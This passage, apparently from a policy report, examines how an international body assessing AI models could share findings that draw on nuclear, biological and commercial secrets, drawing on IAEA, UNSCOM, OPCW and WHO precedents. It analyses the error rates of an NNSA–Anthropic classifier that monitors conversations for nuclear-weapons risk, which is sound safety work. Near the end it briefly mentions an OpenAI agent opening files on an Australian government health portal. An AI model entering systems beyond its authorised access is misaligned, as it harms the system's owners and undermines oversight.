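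As a partial remedy, the manual has officials mark each paragraph separately so that someone can later extract the less sensitive ones. This would work well for a report that covered the three subjects separately, but it would not help with a paragraph that draws on all three annexes. That paragraph would need all three labels, and it is likely to contain the main finding.

Denning's rule can also be too restrictive. It classifies a result by its inputs, whatever the calculation, so a one-word answer based on a thousand secret pages is as restricted as the pages. Myers and Liskov dealt with this by letting owners release results. In their example, researchers analyse patients' records with another party's statistics software, which uses a private database. At first only the software's owner may read the result. The owner then lets the researchers read it, and they may publish it if the study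 includes too many patients for anyone to identify an individual.

A combined body could release a finding in the same way, but Myers and Liskov's last step depends on having many patients. A report on one model from one firm includes no other cases to mask the details.

### When harmless parts make a secret whole

The strictest-label rule assumes that each part already has the right label. Classification by compilation means treating a collection as secret even though no item in it is secret on its own. Judd warns of the same problem with federal biological data.

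FAS's *Classification of Compilations of Information*, another chapter by Quist, argues that officials should rarely classify a compilation of unclassified items. If every item is public, an adversary can collect them too, so classifying the government's copy protects nothing. A related Energy Department rule, sometimes called the keystone principle, requires that when officials divide a secret into parts, at least one essential part stays classified.

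Drawing a line by quantity is also difficult. In a hypothetical case from the FAS chapter, the location of one American missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret. Nobody could say how to classify a list of 23, or of 499. In a real case from 1976, the Defense Department had classified an index of unclassified report titles because the titles together showed where its research was heading. A court ordered it to release all the unclassified entries, which meant every title, but did not decide whether the index had been properly classified.

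The argument is convincing for a list that a clerk could compile. But Quist makes an exception for collections to which an expert adds something by choosing the items or commenting on them. He quotes guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a compilation may be secret because it "represents an official evaluation". A threat assessment is an official evaluation by experts who have picked out what matters. So even under Quist's sceptical rule, a report written entirely from public sources could become secret when the combined body finished it.

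The ODNI manual goes further and allows classification whenever a collection of items reveals a connection that the separate items do not. If no existing guide covers the connection, an official with authority to classify new information must decide. An American analyst at the combined body who noticed a link between an AI test result and a nuclear fact might have to send it to Washington for a decision before telling a colleague in the same office.

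Companies can make a similar claim. Quist notes that US courts have recognised a trade secret in a unique combination of publicly known parts, if it gives its owner a competitive advantage. The combined body could therefore face both security and commercial objections to a paragraph whose facts all came from published sources.

### Several owners and different timetables

Every owner of a merged text can veto new readers, so each extra owner makes a refusal more likely, as with the 20 states approving a warning. A refusal also affects the other owners' material. If the firm objected to one sentence about its training data, it could hold up the biologists' conclusions.

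Myers and Liskov also describe a rule that would make the problem worse over time. Anyone handling data may add restrictions to it, but only the owner, or someone with the owner's authority, may remove them. If next year's assessment quoted this year's, it would keep all of this year's owners and add its own. After a few editions, the body might need consent from a firm that had left or a government that no longer cooperated.

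Clearance times would also differ between the parts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the company can approve its annex in 10 days, a biological panel needs 30, and nuclear reviewers need 120. The merged text would be ready after 120 days if all three work at the same time, and after 160 if they work in sequence. Even in the faster case, the 30 days of government access in the 2026 US order would have ended three months earlier, and the public might already be using the model.

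Even those figures apply only if nobody asks for changes. If the nuclear reviewers remove a sentence, the company may want to check whether the remaining text makes its product look worse. If the company then edits the text, the nuclear reviewers might have to review it again.

The part that stays secret longest can also determine how long the whole document stays secret. The US manual forbids a declassification date on the front of a document that contains Restricted Data. An attached list must show how long each ordinary classified source stays classified, so a later reviewer can work out which of those periods have expired. Until someone does that review, company information that lost its value years ago may stay secret because it is in the same document as a nuclear paragraph.

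### What readers learn from a gap

Removing a secret from a report does not always hide it. Denning describes a program that sets a visible number to zero only if a secret number is zero. If the visible number was nonzero and has not changed after the program runs, an observer knows that the secret number isn't zero, even though the program did nothing. Denning calls this an implicit flow of information. A refusal can work the same way. Myers and Liskov point out that when a program fails a security check while running, the failure may reveal something about the data.

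Suppose that 10 percent of the models a combined body tests raise a real nuclear concern. The body withholds its nuclear findings from ordinary members in 90 percent of those cases, but in only 5 percent of the others. All three percentages are invented. When a member sees that the body has withheld the findings, the chance that the model is a concern is:

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 67 percent

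Before the report arrived, the member would have put the chance at 10 percent. When the findings appear, the chance falls to about 1 percent. The body could prevent the inference by always withholding the findings, but members would then lose reassurance about most models.

Readers can also infer some of what the body withholds. If it hides the name of the firm that built a dangerous model but tells five of its six member firms that their models are not the problem, anyone who learns of those five messages can identify the sixth as the builder. If members receive different versions of a report, two of them can compare copies and see where passages were removed.

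The names of the people involved can be revealing too. FAS's *Classification of Associations of Information*, also by Quist, explains that a manager's name on a distribution list can make an otherwise unclassified report secret if it shows that people on her classified project are interested in the subject. An expert's visit to a laboratory can reveal what is being worked on there, so some Manhattan Project scientists travelled under assumed names. If a combined body invited a specialist in one narrow part of weapons science to a meeting about a particular model, the guest list could reveal what the testers had found. Dates can also be revealing, as they were in the index of withheld records on the US AI framework.

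An institution can sometimes weaken the link between a document and a secret programme by publishing the document under its own name. The FAS chapter describes a document that could appear as unclassified only under another person's name, because the real author's name would have revealed such a link. A combined body might publish its members' material under its own name for the same purpose, as long as readers could not guess which of them had supplied it.

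### Separate annexes

The obvious solution is to keep the three annexes separate. The body could give each annex only to the members allowed to see it, and send everyone a short cover page that reveals nothing restricted. In the example, members would receive 2 + 25 + 5 = 32 copies of annexes. If the body merged the annexes, at most two members could read all three, the equivalent of at most six copies.

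Between 25 and 32 members would get at least one annex, depending on how much the lists overlap, so 14 to 21 would still receive only the cover page. Even so, separate annexes would be a large improvement. The company annex could go out after 10 days instead of 120, an objection from the firm would not delay the biologists, and the firm could at last read something about its own model.

This works as long as each annex has a complete finding, but it fails when the danger depends on how the findings combine. Suppose an attack has two steps, and a group working without the model has a 10 percent chance of completing each. The company annex reports that the model raises the chance for the first step to 40 percent, and the biological annex reports the same increase for the second. If the steps are independent, the model raises the group's chance of success from 1 percent to 16 percent. A member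 who sees only one annex and assumes the other step is as hard as before would estimate 4 percent. These figures are also invented, but the error would arise whenever a model made more than one necessary step easier.

The body cannot put the 16 percent figure on the cover page until the owners of both annexes agree to release it, because the figure draws on both and carries both labels. The body could put it in a further annex for members on both lists. Up to five members could read that annex, compared with the two who could read the merged report, because this finding doesn't depend on the nuclear material. Grouping findings by the secrets they use therefore lets more members read some of them. A finding that needed the nuclear annex would still have at most two readers, and the firm that could fix the model would not be one of them.

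Even a cross-reference from the company annex to a paragraph in the nuclear one reveals that the model's test results have some bearing on nuclear weapons. But if an editor removes every such reference, the members will see annexes that appear unrelated.

Separate annexes also may not keep the connection secret. A member with the biological annex and a member with the company annex could compare them and work out the 16 percent. Allies would be especially likely to do this. By the keystone principle, the body could prevent it only by leaving some essential piece out of at least one annex, which would make that annex less useful to the members allowed to read it.

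The section on the connections would also need an author with permission to read every annex it used. If it used the nuclear annex, the author would have to come from one of the two states on that annex's list, unless those states agreed to admit someone else. The other 38 states and all 6 firms would have to rely on the author's judgement, even if some of those states suspected the author's government of exaggerating the danger.

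## How international inspection bodies have handled state and company secrets

International inspectors have long had to ask governments to trust conclusions based on evidence that most of those governments are not allowed to see. Several existing bodies hold secrets belonging to states and the companies within them, but none handles nuclear, biological and AI secrets together. These bodies get most of their information about companies from governments, or from inspectors whom a government has agreed to admit.

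### Nuclear inspections and borrowed intelligence

Under their safeguards agreements with the IAEA, states without nuclear weapons report how much nuclear material they hold, describe the layout of their plants and let inspectors check. Many of the plants belong to companies, and the design of an enrichment plant can be a trade secret and can also help someone build a bomb.

An older IAEA safeguards document forbids staff to disclose commercial and industrial secrets to anyone except the director general and colleagues he authorises. The IAEA's later model agreement also requires the agency to protect other confidential information. The agency may give its 35-state Board of Governors only the details the Board needs, and it may publish summaries if the Board and the states concerned agree. A state can ask inspectors to read especially sensitive design information on its own premises, so that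 the agency never holds a copy. It can also refuse individual inspectors, which protects secrets but can exclude the people most likely to notice a problem. In September 2023, Iran refused several of the agency's most experienced enrichment specialists.

A company has less control than a state over how its secrets are protected. In the United States, a firm that wants protection for information going to the International Atomic Energy Agency must identify the passage and give its reasons to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission decides after weighing the firm's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with inspectors.

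The IAEA also uses intelligence from its members. Until 1991 it concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and it missed a large secret programme in Iraq. Its Board later confirmed that the agency could use information from other sources. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) bases its assessment on all relevant information available to the agency.

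States that give intelligence to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) attach conditions to it, much as American agencies do with originator control. In 2008 and 2009 the IAEA questioned Iran about documents on suspected weapons research, but some of the states that had supplied them would not let it give Iran copies. The IAEA reported that these limits made it harder to discuss the documents in detail. Iran fairly objected that it could not answer evidence it had not seen, though the objection also gave it an excuse not to answer.

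The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could expose one false claim about Iraq because it received the documents behind it. In early 2003 the United States gave the agency papers that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the war, the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they were forgeries. If the United States had sent only its conclusion, his staff would have had nothing to test. BASIC, a British-American security research group, argues that the CIA had helped the claim persist by failing to pass on details it knew, and that American and British agencies hid information from each other.

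### Libya's sealed weapon documents

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reports that Libya gave Britain and the United States copies of documents on nuclear weapon design and production before the IAEA visited that month. By late January the design drawings were under seal in Washington, where American experts were to open them with IAEA officials present, according to VOA's *Libya Hands Over Nuclear Weapons Design to UN* (2004).

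The IAEA let only staff from nuclear-weapon states examine the documents, because Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars those states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons. Taken literally, this rule prevented ElBaradei, who was Egyptian, from reading evidence his own agency had collected.

Other governments learned that Libya had obtained a weapon design and that the agency thought Libya was still years from a weapon. They had to take the word of a few experts from the five nuclear-weapon states about what the drawings contained. This was easier to accept because Libya had admitted to the programme. If Libya had denied everything, it could have accused those experts of inventing the evidence, and nobody from a neutral country could have checked.

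The agency also had to report intelligence it could not confirm. An official told the Arms Control Association that the agency had "uncorroborated information" that North Korea might have supplied Libya with nuclear material, but no proof. The IAEA (2008) later described checking Libya's account by contacting other member states and talking to people in the smuggling network. A combined body would also need to distinguish tips from findings, especially if its readers could not see the tips.

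The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) protected Libya's drawings better than its own reports. The Los Angeles Times article *Libya's Arms Development Surprises U.N* (2004) described a confidential IAEA report one day after the date on the report and nearly three weeks before the agency released it. A later Los Angeles Times article, *Details told of Libya's nuclear bid* (2008), relied on another leak. The agency sends these reports to many governments, and any of them may benefit from leaking one at the right time. A combined body would be wise to assume, when writing anything it sends to all its members, that newspapers will have it within a day.

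The network led by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had supplied Libya, and its members still had copies of weapon designs elsewhere after Libya's copy was sealed. In 2007, under IAEA supervision, the Swiss government destroyed files, including weapon designs, that it had seized from suspected members. The government considered the files too dangerous to keep, but Swiss prosecutors lost evidence they might have used in court.

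### Iran and the agency's own papers

In a confidential report of 31 May 2025, the IAEA accused Iran of collecting and analysing the agency's highly confidential documents. The agency claimed to have "conclusive evidence", according to the Reuters story *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, published by NDTV. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the incident dated back several years.

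A state that reads its inspectors' papers can learn what they don't know and prepare an explanation. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that Iran did this with International Atomic Energy Agency records from the 2000s. But the newspaper's evidence came from an archive that Israel had taken from Tehran, so Iran could easily dismiss it as the work of an enemy.

Iran rejected the accusation. In a 19-page analysis dated 3 June, it called the agency's language defamatory, according to the Wikipedia article *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents*. It then made a similar accusation against the agency. Its intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, announced that his service had obtained a large collection of files from Israel. Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog* reports that Iran also claimed Israel had been watching the agency.

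An Iranian outlet published some of the files to accuse Grossi of cooperating with Israel. It published them on the day the Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, the first such decision in almost 20 years. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* found no concrete evidence for the accusation in the documents. JNS is a news service sympathetic to Israel, so its judgement should be treated with caution, but Iran had a strong incentive to publish its best evidence first.

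Grossi said that the alleged theft seemed to concern Soreq, an Israeli research centre that the agency inspects, but that he had received no official communication about it. The Ynetnews headline, *IAEA confirms Iran's alleged data theft tied to Israeli nuclear research center*, is more definite than his statement. If he was right, the case shows that a thief can also get some of the agency's secrets from an inspected state, which keeps copies of its correspondence with inspectors.

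Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and Iran suspended all cooperation with the IAEA after the war, Sentinel Colorado reports. In a letter of 2 February 2026, Iran called normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and acts of aggression. According to Newsday, the agency had by then visited at least once every facility the attacks had spared, except a power plant under construction.

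The attacks are enough to explain the break, so nobody can say how much the dispute over documents contributed. But a government that believes inspectors' data will help someone bomb its laboratories has a strong reason to stop supplying it, even if the government is wrong. To answer such a charge, an agency would have to show who had read its files, and the accusing state could still reject the answer.

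### UNSCOM and the one-way rule

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to get rid of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It depended on governments for staff and intelligence. Ewen Buchanan, who joined in 1995, said that "like most of the people, I was provided by a supporting government" (Krasno, 2001, *Yale-UN Oral History Interview*).

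The commission achieved a great deal this way. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels* (Amorim, 1999) reports that it accounted for all but two of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported and oversaw or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. It also uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had hidden until 1995. Some 40 states assisted it. Its last chairman, Richard Butler, said that as Iraq's deception grew, he approved some technical help from intelligence agencies but refused proposals that could have compromised the commission.

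In *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (Scoblic 1999), Butler said he knew that some of his UNSCOM staff were passing assessments and reports to their own governments. He added that he was not talking about Americans. The sharing was predictable, since those governments paid the staff and would decide on their next jobs.

In January 1999 the press reported a more serious allegation, that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq for its own purposes. Butler accepted that people had "credibly argued" that someone might have added an extra circuit to UNSCOM's equipment, but said he hadn't known of this and wouldn't have approved it. The former inspector Scott Ritter went further, charging in Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* that CIA infiltration undermined the mission. Butler called Ritter's account badly wrong, but conceded that he could not rule out something done without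 his knowledge. Both men were defending their own conduct.

Iraq stopped disarmament work in August 1998, and the inspectors left on 16 December, just before American and British air strikes. The spying allegation did not end the inspections, but it affected the Security Council's later decision about whether inspectors should return and under whose control. Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years and could now cite Western newspapers to support the charge.

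The UN Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its chairman, Hans Blix, set out the new arrangements in the Council's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000). The UN would pay most of the staff, who could not take instructions from any government. Experts paid by governments could serve only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. Staff would share the sites and dates of inspections only with colleagues who needed to know.

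Blix also ruled that "the flow of intelligence must be one-way only" (Rice, 2000, *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*). Governments could give the commission information and discuss it to clear up misunderstandings, but would receive no intelligence in return. Some diplomats saw the rule as a response to the spying allegations (Los Angeles Times, 2000, *New U.N. Agency Plans Surprise Inspections in Iraq*). The Council approved the plan within a week of receiving it, although Russia made clear it might still object to how inspectors carried it out.

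The Institute for Science and International Security supported Blix's aim but thought that refusing to share information with governments would be a mistake. When inspectors found a suspicious machine, they had routinely asked the country that supplied it for more details, which revealed that they had found it. If Blix had strictly refused to share information, he would have lost some of the best sources on where Iraq had bought its equipment. Governments could also use inspectors' findings to prosecute companies that broke export laws.

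UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq for less than four months, from November 2002 to March 2003, so the rule had only a short trial. Governments continued to send tips. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, Blix says one tip led to a cache of documents, though he could not tell whether Iraq was hiding its archives with individuals or a scientist had taken work home. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, records his opinion that inspectors needed intelligence but had to examine it critically. Washington had a reason to help without getting anything back because it badly wanted the inspectors to find weapons, but a state with less at stake might not help on those terms.

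A combined body could adopt UNMOVIC's employment rules almost unchanged. It could not copy the one-way rule in full, because its purpose is to tell states and firms what it has found. It would have to release its findings while keeping the supporting evidence confidential, and governments would press for the evidence whenever they disliked a finding.

### Chemical inspections in private factories

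The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the closest precedent for protecting company and state secrets under one set of rules. Since 1997 it has inspected military sites and ordinary chemical plants to enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's negotiators knew that an inspection could expose a factory's processes, and governments held practice inspections at their own plants before agreeing on the text.

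OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* treats information from and about a state as confidential if that state labels it so. The director-general can also impose the label if disclosure would probably harm that state or the convention. OPCW's revised confidentiality policy (2017) divides confidential material into three levels. At each level, harm to a commercial body counts as well as harm to a government.

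| Level | Harm from unauthorised disclosure | Possible examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Some harm to the convention, a state, a firm or a citizen | General reports on inspections, routine confidential letters |
| OPCW Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished details of production processes |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples, site plans, detailed customer lists |

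Need to know determines who may read a document, so even the most sensitive one can go to everyone who needs it, provided they handle it as carefully as its classification level requires.

The organisation also limits what a state can withhold from other members. Every member automatically receives the information it needs to be confident that the others are obeying the convention, including their declarations and general reports on inspections. A state can choose the confidentiality level of its own declaration but cannot stop other members from receiving it. A similar rule in the combined body would remove any single member's veto over information that members had agreed in advance to share.

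The state keeps control of other material. The classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a time limit, and the OPCW needs the state's written consent to declassify the information, even in documents that OPCW staff wrote. A company has no such right. It has to persuade its government to classify the information, and the government could later agree to release it.

### What inspectors see in a plant

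Before an inspection, the state can point out equipment, papers or areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. Inspectors must take into account its proposals for protecting these and may not record irrelevant information. Some documents stay at the plant, where the operator can lock them up between visits. The inspectors' report may contain only facts about compliance, and as far as possible, staff store information in a form that does not identify the plant.

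The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the term "managed access" for letting inspectors in while concealing what they do not need to see. In a challenge inspection, which one member requests because it suspects another of a violation, the host may cover equipment, remove papers from desks and log off computers. It can ask the inspectors to choose a sample of buildings at random instead of visiting them all. It can also limit chemical analysis to whether particular banned or controlled substances are present, so that it does not reveal the rest of a company's formula. A host that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

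Managed access works under the Chemical Weapons Convention because inspectors only need to know whether a plant is making chemical weapons, and much of what the owner wants to hide has no bearing on that. A threat assessor who asks what an AI model might help someone do cannot rule out most of the model as irrelevant in advance. Also, no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so governments have practised the most demanding version of managed access but never used it in a real dispute.

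The United States added its own protections when it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. It does not allow inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad, and its law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The United States might not have joined without these exceptions, but inspections would be much less useful if every state claimed them.

### When someone breaks confidence

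OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The organisation must tell a country at least 30 days before an employee gets access to confidential information about that country. It also records each time a staff member opens a confidential file. These records would help it answer accusations like those Iran has made against the IAEA.

If someone leaks, OPCW's director-general investigates and can discipline the employee or, in serious cases, waive the immunity that protects international officials from national courts. The organisation accepts no liability. A separate Confidentiality Commission hears disputes over breaches that involve both a state and the organisation. Member states elected its first 20 members for two years, and they met in September 1997, according to OPCW's *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission* (1997). Members revised its procedures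 as recently as November 2022, according to the list of documents on OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page.

The commission appears never to have decided a case. This could mean that the organisation keeps secrets well, that states prefer to settle such matters quietly, or that companies do not know when a secret has leaked. Companies cannot bring cases themselves, but American law partly fills this gap by letting a firm sue the US government for harm that international inspectors cause. This approach would also be one answer to the immunity problem a combined body would face.

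The best-known security incidents at the OPCW involved an attempted hack and a leak of internal papers, not company secrets. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers near its headquarters in The Hague with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. In 2019 someone leaked internal papers about an attack in Douma, Syria, including an engineering assessment that conflicted with the organisation's published conclusions. An investigation found that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality. The organisation stood by its conclusions, while critics argued that it had suppressed legitimate dissent.

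A combined body would worry more about a leak like the one in the Douma case than about a stolen recipe. Its analysts will disagree, and if secrecy keeps the disagreement from members, someone who lost the argument may publish one side of it. Members would then judge the assessment from only what the leaker chose to publish.

### The bioweapons protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol under which states would declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. They borrowed ideas from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by early 2000 the draft had an article and an annex on confidentiality.

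On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the draft protocol and that rewording could not fix it. He argued that it would not catch cheats, because a weapons programme could use ordinary equipment in a small, undeclared building. He also argued that honest states would open laboratories that held defence secrets, and drug companies would expose confidential business information. The United States also wanted to protect existing export controls on dangerous biological equipment and materials.

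A drug company risks more from an inspection than most chemical companies do. A swab from a fermenter may pick up living cells of the strain that makes the company's product, and a competitor could grow them. In 2001 it was unusual for an inspected company to risk giving away the asset itself in a sample, rather than only information about it.

Supporters replied that the draft already let the visited state control access during routine visits. Several governments had held practice visits and reported that they could protect confidential information. Drug companies also regularly admit government inspectors to check product safety. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because a company can usually sue the government those inspectors work for, and foreign inspectors might return to a country with a rival industry.

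Critics also pointed out that American negotiators had pushed for weaker visits and then complained that visits would find little. The two American objections conflict to some extent, because letting a host hide more from visitors protects its secrets but makes the visitors' report less useful. The American government concluded that the draft offered too little protection for secrets and that the reports would not be useful enough. Supporters thought that even a limited visit would make cheating harder to organise and give states a way to clear up suspicions.

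Butler had said that weak inspections in Iraq "could be worse than nothing" if they gave a false sense of security, which supports the American side. But a weak inspection does harm if governments treat a clean visit as proof of innocence, and probably does not if they treat it as one modest piece of evidence.

A few weeks after the rejection, the New York Times reported that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects, including one that built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment. The government considered the work defensive and legal. Some critics suspected that the wish to hide such projects had influenced the rejection more than concern for companies had. The Times report is consistent with that suspicion but does not prove it, since a government can have both reasons.

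Negotiations on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention stopped in 2001 and members suspended them indefinitely, as SIPRI's *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* notes. The convention still has no inspectorate. A state with a large biotechnology industry and a large biodefence programme preferred no system to one it thought would fail to protect its secrets. The states with the most to lose from a combined body would be in the same position, and they hold most of the data.

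### Confidential outbreak alerts

The World Health Organization deals with secrets that usually lose their value within weeks. A government that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourism, so it has a reason to wait until it is certain, but other governments need the warning before then.

Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, a state must notify the WHO of a potentially serious event within 24 hours of assessing it. Article 11 tells the WHO to send other states, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a public health risk. National health officials can read such alerts on a secure website. The WHO does not, however, pass on everything at once. Unless the reporting state agrees otherwise, it must generally hold back that state's notifications until one of several conditions applies:

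- the WHO has declared an international emergency;
- it has confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries;
- there is evidence that control measures are unlikely to succeed, or that the state lacks the capacity to carry them out;
- international travel or trade makes immediate control measures necessary.

The WHO must consult the affected state before releasing the information, but the state cannot veto the release once a condition for it is met. The WHO may then also inform the public if other information about the event is already public and people need a reliable account. The regulations also let the WHO act on reports from other sources, such as doctors and newspapers, after asking the affected government to verify them. If the government refuses to cooperate, the WHO can share what it has when the danger justifies it.

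China's concealment of SARS in 2003 had persuaded many governments to accept these terms, which COVID-19 later tested. The WHO learned of the cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked China for information the next day. On 5 January 2020 it sent governments a confidential alert and issued a public notice. Confidentiality therefore did little to delay the first warning. The larger problem was that the warning contained too little information about how the disease spread. The WHO did not have that information, and a rule on sharing could not have provided it.

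An independent panel that reviewed the response to COVID-19 recommended in 2021 that the WHO be free to publish information about possible pandemics immediately, without a government's approval. That would save time, but a government that expects immediate publicity may report later or say less. Article 11 of the International Health Regulations is a compromise that keeps a state's report confidential for a short period and sets out in advance what will end that confidentiality. Companies do not have access to the WHO's secure website, so a vaccine manufacturer must wait for a public notice or hear from a government.

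### How far the precedents reach for AI firms

Chemical companies have admitted international inspectors for almost three decades, and no large theft of trade secrets by an inspector has become public. This is encouraging for an AI company asked to do the same, but some thefts may have stayed hidden. A company that found a competitor using its process might never discover how the competitor got it, or might keep quiet if it did.

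The chemical companies also had to accept inspections, because members of the convention must pass laws requiring their industries to cooperate. The OPCW's record therefore does not show whether companies would accept such inspections voluntarily. The American government's early access to AI models currently depends on the developers' consent, and none of the bodies described here has had to persuade a private firm to join.

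An AI model is more like a drug company's production strain than a chemical plant, because a copy works as well as the original. OPCW inspectors leave sensitive papers at the plant, which suggests that AI assessors should leave a model's weights with the company. However, AI assessors may need to keep their questions secret from the company, which chemical inspectors seldom have to do.

A combined body could face a commercial version of UNSCOM's staffing problem. Few people outside the leading AI companies know how to examine their models, so the body might have to borrow engineers from one company to assess another. An engineer who expects to return to her old employer would have the same divided loyalty as an inspector on a government's payroll. The UN solved this by employing the inspectors itself, which would be expensive at AI salaries. The OPCW's five-year secrecy agreements would not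 fully solve the problem, because they only forbid disclosure, and an engineer can use what she learned at a rival company without telling anyone where it came from.

Companies would also have to decide whether to trust their governments to represent them. At the OPCW, the state classifies a company's information and handles any dispute. An American AI company might accept this until the US government wanted to withhold or release a finding against the company's wishes.

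The WHO's rules suit incident reports better than an inspection regime does, because the reports have to go out quickly and become much less sensitive once the problem is fixed. OpenAI could have told a combined body in confidence that its agent had opened files on the Australian health portal. Under a rule like Article 11, the body could have warned Australia as soon as it confirmed that the agent had entered another government's system, even if OpenAI objected. But the body could not have used this rule until OpenAI reported the incident.

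## Sharing a reduced version: indicators, access tiers and outside reviewers

The owner of a secret may refuse to share it but still release a reduced version. American nuclear officials gave Anthropic a list of warning signs without the weapons knowledge behind them. Microsoft researchers published a finding about DNA screening and left the riskiest data with a third party. OpenAI let three outsiders read its internal records, then edited what they could publish. All three arrangements gave useful information to people who could not have had the original, but readers must take some of the claims on trust.

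### Warning signs without the weapons data

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, began working with Anthropic in April 2024. Its staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers from Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic says only that this testing took place in a "secure environment". *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a summary of an article in WIRED, identifies that environment as a Top Secret Amazon cloud service that the Energy Department already used.

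The testers could presumably judge Claude's answers against classified knowledge, but they could not have fully explained those judgements to Anthropic's engineers, since much of that knowledge is Restricted Data. So the agency wrote a list of indicators that help separate worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to have it.

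Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or benign. NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic generated hundreds of these from NNSA's examples, some harmful and some benign, ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

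Anthropic thought getting a security agency and a private company to work together was harder than the engineering. It planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. If developers can all use the same list, officials only have to decide once what is safe to release.

### What the test results imply

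In the test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also reported the 94.8 percent detection rate and the absence of false alarms.

Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were harmful, but the three figures together reveal it. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. If *h* is the harmful share of the prompts, then:

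1 − 0.052*h* = 0.962, so *h* = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

About 73 percent of the prompts were therefore harmful, though the published figures are rounded and the share could be from 71 to 75 percent. Accuracy depends heavily on this share. If only a tenth of the prompts had been harmful, the same classifier would have been 99.5 percent accurate.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. With about 300, some 220 were harmful and some 80 benign. Making no mistakes on 80 benign prompts is a good result, but it is a small test. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of benign conversations would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 80 of them without an error:

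(1 − 0.037)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05

By the usual statistical standard, then, the test cannot exclude a false-positive rate of up to about 3.7 percent.

Even a rate that low can be a problem in real traffic, because almost every conversation is benign. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 10,000 is actually concerning. Out of a million conversations, 100 are concerning, and the classifier catches about 95 of them. The number of benign conversations it also flags depends on the false-positive rate.

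| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 percent | 95 | about 37,000 | 0.3 percent |
| 1 percent | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 95 | about 1,000 | 9 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 95 | about 100 | 49 percent |

At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. At 0.01 percent, about half would be. To show that the rate was no higher than 0.01 percent, Anthropic and NNSA would have needed to test roughly 30,000 benign prompts without an error.

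The table may be too pessimistic. If the benign test prompts were about nuclear subjects, they were harder to classify than most of what people ask Claude, so the false-positive rate across all traffic could be much lower. But invented prompts tend to be clearly harmful or clearly benign, and Anthropic found real traffic "more complex and surprising". After Anthropic began running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's conversations, events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about those events. A second program, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, correctly identified these conversations as discussions of current affairs.

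If the second stage removed 99 of every 100 false flags and kept all the correct ones, the share of correct flags at a 1 percent rate would rise from under 1 percent to about 49 percent. Anthropic did not publish an error rate for either stage in real use, but it reported that the classifier caught harmful prompts from some of its own testers, who had not known it was running. The classifier can therefore work outside the original test, though these prompts were deliberately harmful and so probably among the easier ones to recognise.

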